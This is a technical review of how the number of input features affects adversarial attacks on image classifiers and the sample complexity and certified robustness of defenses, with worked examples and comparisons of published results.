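In principle, an attacker needs very few directions to fool a network on any single image. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that if the network is roughly linear near the image, the shortest successful change is parallel to the difference between the gradients of the correct class's score and the closest competing class's score. This change therefore lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. That space varies from image to image, and an attacker who can't see inside the model doesn't know where it is. Liu and colleagues estimated a useful subspace from a different model and different data, and searching within it made several existing black-box attacks more efficient.

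This matters to anyone who uses the k/d rule to assess a real system. Suppose a linear model has 500 features, 50 with a weight of 1 and 450 with a weight of 0.1, and an attacker controls 50 of them. The budget they need, relative to an attacker with all 500, depends heavily on which 50:

| Features the attacker controls | L-infinity budget needed | L2 budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 with large weights | 1.9 times | 1.04 times |
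| A random 50 (the k/d rule) | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 50 with small weights | 19 times | 10 times |

If a defender knows which features are exposed, it is safer to run the attack on exactly those features than to rely on the average.

### What the rule implies about adding features

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that an attack confined to k dimensions is effectively equivalent to an unrestricted attack on k-dimensional data. The equivalence fails once someone retrains the model, which limits their experiment's use as an easy way to study input size. In their experiment, the weights and clean accuracy stay the same as k changes, and the model still receives the other d − k features unaltered.

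In a random network, by contrast, the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√d as the input dimension d grows, so the attacker gains less. The table compares the largest shift in the score.

| What changes | Shift under an L-infinity cap | Shift under an L2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| k rises from 2,500 to 10,000 in one fixed model | 4 times as large | 2 times as large |
| d rises from 2,500 to 10,000 in a new random network, all features changeable | 2 times as large | Unchanged |

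Retraining also lets the model use any information in the new features, so the clean score may grow too. The k/d rule therefore describes what an attacker gains from access to more of an existing model's inputs. It can't show whether a larger model would be weaker.

The effect of new features also depends on whether the attacker can change them. In the Gaussian example with 100 features, a signal of 0.1 and an L-infinity cap of 0.15, accuracy under attack was 31%. Suppose the designer adds 300 equally informative features and again gives every feature the same weight. If the attacker can change all 400, accuracy under attack falls to 16%. If they can still change only the original 100, it rises to 89%.

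## Do features that carry no information help the attacker?

The 300 extra features in the last example helped identify the class. Other features carry no information, such as a plain border around every scanned form or a table column with the same value for every customer. They can still help an attacker if changing them changes the model's output.

Data can fail to vary in some directions even when every feature varies. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to brighten and darken together, so photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data vary around a typical point, and the dimension gap is the input dimension d minus the intrinsic dimension. The data manifold is the surface, usually curved, that these directions trace out. An attack is off-manifold if it moves the input away from that surface.

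One way to estimate intrinsic dimension compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first if the data lie along a line, but only 2% further if they fill 30 dimensions. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, used this method and two others to estimate between 13 and 38 dimensions for MNIST, which has 784 features, and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Principal component analysis (PCA) of a whole dataset gives higher numbers, because covering a curved surface takes more straight directions than the surface has dimensions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, needed 153 components to capture 95% of the variance in MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10,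 which is still far fewer than the number of features in either dataset.

### What training leaves behind

Suppose a linear model has one feature that is zero in every training example. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so the weight on this feature keeps its random starting value. An attacker can still move the score by changing the feature, as with the leftover weights on copied pixels.

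If the feature is always 0.5 instead, training does change its weight, which then acts as part of the threshold. With many features fixed at 0.5, training changes all their weights by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

Thousands of leftover weights can do a lot of harm together, even though each one does little. The model in the table has one useful feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1), and is trained until that feature has a weight of 3. The added features are always zero and have starting weights of size 1/√d.

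| Unused features | L-infinity cap that reaches the threshold | L2 change that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The leftover weights have an L2 norm of about 1 regardless of how many there are, but their L1 norm grows as √d. Uninformative features therefore hardly help an L2 attacker here but greatly help an L-infinity attacker.

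Longer training reduces the problem slowly. Doubling the useful weight to 6 raises the cap in the bottom row only to about 0.06. Melamed and colleagues point out that the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so training effectively stops.

Features that vary at random are less of a problem than constant ones, because the model can learn to ignore them. Suppose a least-squares fit has 1,000 features of pure noise with variance 1, and the labels also have noise of variance 1. With 10,000 samples, a typical weight is about 0.01, and an L-infinity perturbation of 0.1 can shift the prediction by about 0.8. With 100,000 samples, the shift falls to about 0.25. More data would not shrink the leftover weights on constant features.

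### Unused directions in a two-layer network

Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks in which gradient descent trains only the first layer. Their data lie exactly in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d directions unused. With high probability, the part of the gradient that points along the unused directions has an L2 length of at least

√(½ × share of neurons active × ℓ/d).

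If half the neurons are active and 90% of the directions are unused, this is 0.47, regardless of d.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds, so they also constructed one. Moving any input in the subspace along a single direction perpendicular to the data, with the sign chosen by the predicted class, can flip the network's label. The length of the move required is at most proportional to the network's score at that input, multiplied by √(d/ℓ) and divided by the fraction of neurons that are active and push towards the other label. If the score and that fraction are fixed, raising ℓ/d, the share of directions the data doesn't use, from 10% to 90% cuts this bound to a third. Raising the share further can cut the bound by only another 5%.

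The proof requires many more unused directions than hidden neurons. For 150,528 features and 100 neurons, it requires about 67,000. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their proof technique and leave norms other than L2 to future work.

### A theorem about the dimension gap

Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover starting weights are not the main cause of off-manifold attacks, because if training runs to convergence, the trained weights grow without limit and the leftover ones become negligible by comparison. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks that have converged in this sense, so the starting weights don't matter in those networks.

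The theorem assumes that the data form k clusters, each with one label, in r intrinsic dimensions. A distance-preserving map places the clusters in a space with d features. Each cluster then receives its own random shift in every feature, and each point receives a little noise. The off-manifold attack may use only the g = d − r directions perpendicular to the original ones.

Each of these directions still gives a faint clue about the class, because its value is nearly the same for all points in a cluster but differs between clusters. The trained network uses those clues and the attacker reverses them, much as in the earlier examples with many weak features. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a border that looks the same in every image.

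If the shifts are as large as the assumptions allow, the sizes of attack that suffice are, up to constants,

L2: √(r/k) × √(d/g),

L-infinity: √(r × d × log g) / g.

With r = 100, increasing the gap from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the L2 figure by about 5% and the L-infinity figure to about an eighth of its value. As the gap grows, the L2 figure levels off and the L-infinity figure tends to zero. The network still classifies new clean points correctly with high probability.

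The cluster centres must have length √r and be nearly perpendicular to each other, and the points must stay close to their centres. Taken literally, the constants in the proof require an intrinsic dimension of more than two million even for two clusters, while the image datasets above have an intrinsic dimension of roughly 30. The scaling could still hold more widely, since proofs like this often use loose constants.

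In simulations with 1,000 training points and r = 100, Haldar and colleagues recorded the attack strength that reduced accuracy to 10%. As d grew, the L2 strength of off-manifold attacks followed the predicted scaling, and unrestricted attacks moved increasingly into off-manifold directions. But the L-infinity size of on-manifold attacks also approached zero, because the simulation's random map spread each original direction over all the features. A shrinking L-infinity threshold therefore appears whenever a change of fixed L2 length can spread over more features, whether the attack is on or off the manifold.

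In these simulations the gap and the input dimension rose together. A second set held d at 2,000 and varied r, and the networks became more robust as r increased. This does not isolate the effect of the gap, because the cluster centres also had a typical length of √r. Going from 10 to 1,000 intrinsic dimensions would move the classes ten times further apart, which would by itself make the model more robust.

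### Grey borders and sharper photographs

Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide turns a 28 × 28 image into a 34 × 34 one, which raises d from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distance between any two digits. They trained a small convolutional network at each border width, either for ten passes through the data or until the loss reached 0.02. They repeated the ten-pass experiment 30 times.

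Wider borders made the networks easier to fool under both L2 and L-infinity budgets. As the borders widened, the L2 change needed to reduce accuracy to a low level fell at first and then levelled off. Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, showed the same pattern under L-infinity attacks.

This is good evidence that uninformative pixels can weaken a trained network. The leftover-weight explanation accounts for it at least as well as the theorem does, since the border is identical for every class and training stopped early. The network's filters learn to detect strokes inside the digit, and they also respond to strokes an attacker draws in the border. The next layer probably passes those responses on through weights that training did little to correct.

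A defender can crop off the border, which discards the attacker's changes there and leaves changes to the digit no larger than the budget allowed without the border. Any classifier for the original digits, applied after cropping, is therefore as robust on the padded digits as on the originals, under either budget.

Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on photographs from two ImageNet classes, dogs and churches, at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The input dimension rose 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, while the nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension rose only from 28.9 to 31.3. They attacked the networks using PGD with L-infinity caps of up to 16/255. Averaged over 30 training runs, robust accuracy was lower at higher resolutions.

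They attribute this to the gap. But when the intrinsic dimension barely changes, the gap is practically the same number as d. The √d growth in random networks predicts the same result, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Training examples cover little of the space around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, focus on codimension, the difference between the dimension of the input space and that of the data manifold. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the manifold, a region that has all d dimensions of the input space even if the manifold has only two. Adversarial training covers only the balls of radius ε around the training examples.

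Suppose the data fill a flat square, and the training examples form a grid just dense enough for the balls around them to cover it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound then implies that the balls cover at most π/d of the surrounding region, where d is the number of features. This limit is 31% with 10 features and 0.6% with 500.

One experiment tested this on two parallel planes 2 units apart, with every other feature fixed at zero. A network adversarially trained on 450 examples with an L2 budget of 1 was still vulnerable to attacks with smaller budgets, and these attacks became easier as the number of constant features grew. Even with 6,498 examples, the network was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450, which labelled each attacked input by its closest training example and made no mistakes.

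An attacker can't change a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction by altering a constant feature. Changing such a feature by t adds t² to the squared L2 distance to every training example, so the closest example remains the closest. Changes to useful features can alter the prediction, and an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it on MNIST.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of attacks on networks trained to separate two concentric circles. With 500 directions perpendicular to the circles, 93% of perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular. Practically every random direction would be too, so this isn't evidence that attacks favor unused directions. With only one perpendicular direction, the figure was 88%, compared with 11% expected by chance, but that direction is the radius, which is also the shortest way to the other circle.

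In a related account, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that during training the decision boundary first settles close to the data manifold, then forms shallow dimples around the examples to put each one on the correct side. A short step off the manifold is then enough to cross the boundary.

### When high intrinsic dimension is the problem

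Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack*, make a similar-sounding claim, but about the intrinsic dimension itself. They study retrieval, where a system ranks stored items by their distance from a query. The attacker perturbs the query to move a target item up or down the ranking.

In m intrinsic dimensions, the number of items within a given distance grows roughly as that distance to the power m. The hundredth-nearest item is then about 100^(1/m) times as far away as the nearest. That ratio is 10 in two dimensions but only 1.17 in 30, so in 30 dimensions a much smaller relative change can make the hundredth item the nearest.

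| What changes | Dimension-gap argument | Intrinsic-dimension argument |
|---|---|---|
| Constant features are added | Easier to attack | No change |
| The data vary in more directions, d unchanged | Harder to attack | Easier to attack |

Both arguments can be right because they describe different weaknesses: how a trained network extrapolates to regions without training data, and how close together the data are. The second weakness affects even a nearest-neighbour system that perfectly ignores unused directions. A large gap also tends to go with classes that fill very little of the input space, which is a condition for a robust classifier to exist.

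### The dimension of the region a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the network instead of the data. For each class, they examined the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with at least 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from images of random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the probability of the class until it reached 90%.

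They then computed the participation ratio of the samples,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. They also used the nearest-neighbour estimate, which gives only a lower bound for sets this large.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy under an L-infinity cap of 8/255 rose, to about 250 in the most robust networks. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet50 had a ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. Among robust ImageNet networks, the ratio also tended to fall as robust accuracy rose.

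Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a region extending in nearly every direction must pass close to any image, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it. In a toy model with 3,072 features, the average squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

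The correlation supports this explanation less than it appears to, because the sampling method could produce part of the correlation by itself. If a network is easy to fool, the search reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, so the sample is still almost pure noise and varies in every direction.

A high ratio also doesn't imply vulnerability. In the earlier comparison on the unit cube, the classifier that checks only the first feature and the one that sums all 3,072 each assign half the cube to a class, with a participation ratio of about 3,071. But the single-feature classifier is far more robust under an L-infinity cap. A model that correctly ignores uninformative directions will always have a class region that extends along them.

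### Removing, shrinking and penalising

The most direct remedy is to delete the unused directions before classification. This works completely for constant features, as with the cropped border. For photographs, a defender could keep only the leading PCA components, which discards the part of the attack outside them.

This defense fails if the attack works inside the components that remain. For example, a defender who keeps the smooth patterns in photographs keeps the ones that the low-frequency attack on ResNet50 used. PCA can also leave the L-infinity attacker's advantage intact. If a retained component spreads evenly over 10,000 pixels, an attacker limited to 0.01 per pixel can still move the input by 1 along it. MNIST needs 153 components, but its local dimension is nearer 15, so most of the retained directions are still unused around any given digit.

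Smaller starting weights leave less weight on unused features after training. In the linear example with 10,000 unused features, starting with weights of size 1/d instead of 1/√d raises the cap the attacker needs from 0.03 to 0.75. Melamed and colleagues proved that the same change shrinks the part of a two-layer network's gradient that falls on unused features to at most 1/√d.

Researchers took a three-layer network with MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components, divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, and attacked 200 points. Smaller starting weights increased the L2 distance to the decision boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks outside the 32 components, but made almost no difference for attacks within them.

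An L2 penalty also shrinks the leftover weights, as it would for the enlarged digits, but the benefit depends on how long training lasts. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0001, the leftover weights are still at 90% of their original size after 10,000 steps. Shrinking them to the level in Melamed and colleagues' guarantee for 10,000 features would take about 495,000 steps.

Neither remedy does much if the network has learned to use the off-manifold directions. In Haldar and colleagues' simulations, where each cluster had its own shift, making the starting weights a hundred times smaller improved robustness only slightly. A penalty of 0.1 over 500 steps also helped only slightly, although it should have reduced any weights left over from initialization to under 1% of their starting size. The network had learned the weights that mattered from the data, and a penalty strong enough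 to remove them would also weaken the weights the classifier needs.

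## What does a larger input cost the defender?

A defender can delete a constant border without losing information, but informative features have to stay, and the model has to learn weights for them that keep it accurate under attack. Under a fixed L-infinity cap, a larger input can make defense harder in two ways. First, training may need more examples. Second, some robustness proofs get weaker as the number of features, d, grows. Only a proof can guarantee that no permitted change alters the label, because an attack is a search that can miss such a change.

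### Accuracy from one example

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of training examples that robust and ordinary classifiers need. Their first model has two equally common classes with averages θ and −θ, where θ has an L2 length of about √d for inputs with d features. A typical feature therefore averages about 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Each feature has independent, normally distributed noise whose standard deviation σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4).

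If the constant in σ is small enough, a single labelled example gives 99% accuracy on new ones. The learner flips the example's sign if it came from the negative class and uses the result as the weights. On a new positive example, the class averages contribute about d to the score. The noise in the two examples is independent, so its contributions mostly cancel, leaving about σ²√d, a small fraction of d.

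An L-infinity attacker can exploit the errors in the weights without letting them cancel, because the largest shift is ε‖w‖₁. A learner with n examples averages them, which leaves an error of about σ/√n in each weight. If this is much larger than 1, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√n, and the clean score of d survives the attack only if

n > 0.64 × ε²σ².

Since σ² grows as √d, the number of examples needed does too. The table uses σ = ½d^(1/4), class averages of exactly ±1 on each feature and a cap of 0.25.

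| Features, d | Noise per feature, σ | Clean accuracy, one example | Robust accuracy, one example | Examples for 99% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | over 99.9% | 47% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | over 99.9% | about 0% | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 50 | over 99.9% | about 0% | 117 |

A robust classifier exists at every input size. If a learner knew the class averages exactly, the attack would reduce the score by only a quarter.

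Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm, linear or not, avoids this growth. If n is below roughly ε²√d / log d, robust accuracy is at best about 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves. In the proof, θ is random, and the learner's best estimate of it after n examples is a list of d small numbers. The attacker subtracts this estimate from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attack stays within the cap if the largest of the d numbers is below ε. The logarithm appears because the largest of d normally distributed numbers is about √(2 log d) times the size of a typical one.

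The condition n > 0.64ε²σ² doesn't contain d. The required n grows as √d only because the model makes each feature noisier as d rises. If σ stayed at 5, two examples would be enough for a million features. The result therefore applies when individual features get weaker as their number grows, not to larger inputs in general.

### Features that are nearly black or white

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every feature is either 1 or −1 and matches a fixed pattern for the example's class with probability ½ + τ, where τ is proportional to d^(−1/4). With 10,000 features and τ = 0.1, each feature matches 60% of the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. Linear classifiers can withstand perturbations only up to a cap of about 3τ, and at caps of that order they again need roughly √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

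However, a classifier that first rounds every feature to 1 or −1 needs only one example to resist any cap below 1, because rounding undoes the attack. This may explain why networks reach high robust accuracy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. In experiments, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST training examples that a network needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

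A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified almost all of its training images under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. These experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data, but they don't test the √d rate, because Schmidt and colleagues varied the number of examples and not d.

### Limiting the L1 norm of the weights

In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) studied the gap between training and test error without assuming a particular data distribution. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels on a given set of inputs. If it is low, no classifier in the family can do much better on the training data than on new data.

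For linear classifiers whose weights have an Lp norm of at most W, they proved that an L-infinity attack adds a term of order

εW × d^(1/q) / √n, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The result is tight up to a constant factor. The attacker's shift is ε‖w‖₁, and weights with an Lp norm of W can have an L1 norm as large as W × d^(1/q). The term therefore grows as √d under a limit on the L2 norm. Under a limit on the L1 norm, q is infinite and d^(1/q) equals 1, so the term does not depend on dimension. With ε = 0.1, W = 1 and 10,000 examples, going from 100 to 10,000 features raises the term from 0.01 to 0.1 under an L2 limit but leaves it at 0.001 under an L1 limit.

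An L1 penalty also narrowed the gap in their MNIST experiments, for both a linear classifier and a four-layer network. L-infinity adversarial training of a linear regression acts much like such a penalty. A narrower gap doesn't guarantee a better classifier, though, since a strict limit can stop the model from fitting the training data.

The theory is less complete for networks. Yin and colleagues proved that a √d term also appears when only the spectral norms of the weight matrices are limited. Their dimension-free result for two-layer networks uses a surrogate loss that overestimates the damage. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such a bound doesn't limit the gap for the real adversarial loss.

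Their experiment on dimension is hard to interpret. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits with 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels, and the gap widened as the images grew. But to keep each image's L2 norm constant, they halved the brightness whenever they copied a pixel into a 2 × 2 block. The perturbation budget stayed fixed, so it doubled relative to pixel brightness at each step. Ribeiro and Schön criticised this scaling mismatch, which could account for the whole trend.

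### What later work changed

Most of the extra examples don't need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan et al., 2019) trains a rough classifier in the same Gaussian model on just enough labelled examples for ordinary accuracy, uses it to guess labels for a larger unlabelled set, and averages that set as before. Wrong guesses weaken the signal in the average, but the noise still cancels, so the final classifier is robust. The total number of inputs still grows as √d. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai et al., 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reach similar conclusions. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images and reached 62.5% robust accuracy at a cap of 8/255, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, the training method they built on.

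Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, separated the effect of the attack from the effect of dimension. The best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes is the best ordinary classifier for a harder problem, with the class averages moved as close together as the attacker's budget allows. A learner's excess error over this classifier shrinks as d/n, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples. This is the same rate as in ordinary classification, so the attack increases the amount of data needed by weakening the signal.

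How much the attack weakens the signal depends on how the signal is spread across the features. In one of their examples, the noise has variance 1 and the attack can change each feature by at most 6/√d. If the class average is 6/√d on every feature, the attack removes all the signal and no classifier does better than chance. If the average is 6 on the first feature and zero on the rest, the classes are just as far apart, but for large d the best classifier's error under attack is about one in a billion.

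Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for Gaussian and Bernoulli data models, extra training examples can initially widen the difference in clean test error between adversarially trained and standard models.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, considered data that some linear classifier labels perfectly even under attack. If the classes are barely far enough apart for this, every learning method has a robust error of at least order d/n on some distribution. An ordinary maximum-margin classifier has a clean error of order 1/n on the same data. The errors differ because only one boundary leaves enough room on both sides, and finding it takes many examples near the edges of the classes. This holds for both L2 and L-infinity budgets.

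If an L2 margin γ still separates the classes after any permitted attack, a perceptron trained on attacked examples has a robust error of order (D/γ)²/n, where D is the L2 diameter of the data after all permitted changes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this as independent of dimension. Under an L-infinity cap, however, D is at least 2ε√d, so the bound stays constant as d grows only if γ also grows as √d. That can happen when every feature separates the classes by more than the attacker can remove.

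*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that, in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever changes the attacker may make. The number of examples is proportional to the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The best earlier bound could be exponential in the VC dimension. Montasser's optimal rate assumes that some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, while Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover the case where none is.

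Both methods train many robust classifiers on random samples of the training data and take a majority vote. An attacker may be able to fool each classifier with a different change, but has to find one change that fools at least half of them.

These theorems are compatible with the √d gap, which Schmidt and colleagues showed on an easy distribution where ordinary learning needs only one example. In the worst case, ordinary learning of linear classifiers already needs on the order of d examples, because their VC dimension is d + 1. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 57 papers and concluded that robustness takes more samples when inputs have more features. That conclusion is too general, since the Gaussian model with constant noise is a counterexample.

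### Proving that no attack exists

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label of a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) studies a method that can provide one for any base classifier. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote.

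Suppose a share p of the copies get the winning label. An attacker who moves the input by an L2 length of r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The votes change most if the base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to this move, in which case the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The winning label therefore keeps its majority against every change with

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and 97.7% of the votes, the certified L2 radius is 1. The formula for the radius doesn't contain the input dimension d. In practice, the defender has to estimate the vote share p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee is statistical. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error.

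For an input with d dimensions, an L-infinity cap of e permits an L2 change of up to e√d. An L2 radius of R therefore certifies an L-infinity cap of R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes.

| Images | Features, d | Cap certified by an L2 radius of 1 | L2 radius needed for a common cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.018 (4.6/255) | 1.7 for 8/255 |
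| ImageNet, 224 pixels a side | 150,528 | 0.0026 (0.66/255) | 6.1 for 4/255 |

Even with 99.9% of the votes, a radius of 6.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2, twice the entire brightness range.

Dividing a certified L2 radius by √d to get a per-feature cap can greatly understate a model's robustness. For example, if a classifier only checks whether the first feature exceeds 0.5, and an input's first feature is 0.8, the label stays the same under any cap below 0.3. Smoothing certifies an L2 radius of 0.3 for this input, which converts to a cap of only 0.0054 with 3,072 features and 0.0008 with 150,528. The conversion loses nothing for a linear classifier that weights all features equally, because the most harmful L2 change is spread evenly across them.

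### Whether different noise would help

Three papers in 2020 examined whether another noise distribution could avoid the √d loss. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues) proved that for a wide class of independent noise distributions, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius falls as 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, while for noise drawn uniformly from an L-infinity ball, the radius falls faster, as 1/d.

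Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that, for a fixed cap ε, a guarantee that holds for every base classifier requires the noise variance on 99% of the features to grow in proportion to dε². They conclude that the noise eventually overwhelms the image as d grows. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that no smoothing method that uses only the vote share p can give useful certificates at L-infinity radii above the order of 1/√d.

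These limits don't account for redundancy between pixels, which lets larger images tolerate more noise. If each pixel is copied into a b × b block, a base classifier that first averages each block divides the noise by b, so the defender can use noise b times as large and get the same votes. The L2 radius and √d both grow by a factor of b, so the certified L-infinity cap stays the same. Photographs with real detail probably fall between this case and one in which the noise can't increase.

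Units also matter for a limit on L2 certificates that *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes as shrinking with 1/√d. The limit is 5/√d times a radius that measures the total length of the noise. Normal noise with a fixed σ has a length of about σ√d, so the limit stays near 5σ at every d.

Defenders can also gather more information about the base classifier than its vote share. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions a method that certifies larger radii by computing many moments of the classifier, but takes 100 times as long. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites improvements from first- and second-order information about the classifier. Adjusting the noise level to each input seems less promising, because *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021)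 found that it has its own curse of dimensionality.

### Certificates without noise

The limits on smoothing don't apply to methods that analyse the network's weights directly. For a linear classifier, the exact L-infinity certificate is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁. For a small deep network, a verifier can bound the outputs for all inputs within the cap. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains seven-layer networks for this purpose, using caps of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 1/255 on TinyImageNet, whose images have 12,288 features. The smaller cap may be a sign that larger images are harder to certify, but TinyImageNet also has 200 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10.

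Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how much the scores can change per unit of L2 distance, so a large enough lead for the winning label certifies the prediction. The table shows earlier networks that *LipNeXt* (2026) uses for comparison, certified at an L2 radius of 108/255, or about 0.42.

| Network and dataset | Features, d | Classes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of clean accuracy |
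|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL X-Large, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 73.3% | 47.1% | 64% |
| SLL X-Large, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 47.8% | 22.2% | 46% |
| BRONet, Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 200 | 41.2% | 12.1% | 29% |

The share drops between the first two rows with no change in d, so the further drop on Tiny-ImageNet can't be attributed to dimension.

*LipNeXt* scales this approach to billions of parameters and improves on nearly all the earlier results. The exception is CIFAR-10 at this radius, where an older network, AOL Large, has the highest certified accuracy, 49.0%. The radius converts to an L-infinity cap of just under 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and just under 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet.

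### The best results against actual attacks

Accuracy against actual attacks is much higher than certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, puts the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues achieved this by adversarially training on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and their scaling law predicts that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰. The review also cites Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the training data adds about 5 percentage points to the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks. Robustness clearly requires a lot of data, but all these CIFAR-10 figures are for 3,072 features, so they don't show how the required data and computation grow with d.

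On ImageNet, the ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues trained in 2023 reached 56% robust accuracy at a cap of 4/255. That is lower than the CIFAR-10 record, even though CIFAR-10 studies commonly use a cap twice as large, 8/255. Part of the difference probably comes from ImageNet having 1,000 classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten.

Even so, the comparison shows less than a full √d penalty. √d is seven times as large for ImageNet inputs as for CIFAR-10, which would shrink a cap of 8/255 to about 1.1/255. The ConvNeXt-B kept about three quarters of its clean accuracy at more than three times that cap. This agrees with the results on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, where strong enough PGD training removed the effect of resolution.

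## How can attacks be compared across datasets with different numbers of features?

Researchers usually report robust accuracy at one customary budget per dataset, and these budgets differ. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual L-infinity cap is 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For each cap, the table gives the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every feature by the full cap. This length is the cap times √d, where d is the number of features.

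| Dataset | Features, d | L-infinity cap | L2 length of the full change | Common L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | varies |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2 or 3 |

These budgets differ in both the cap on each feature's change and the maximum length of the whole perturbation. From MNIST to ImageNet, the cap shrinks 19-fold while d grows 192-fold. The maximum length is smallest for CIFAR-10, whose d lies between the other two. A graph of the three robust accuracies against d would therefore reflect differences in the attack budget as well as in d.

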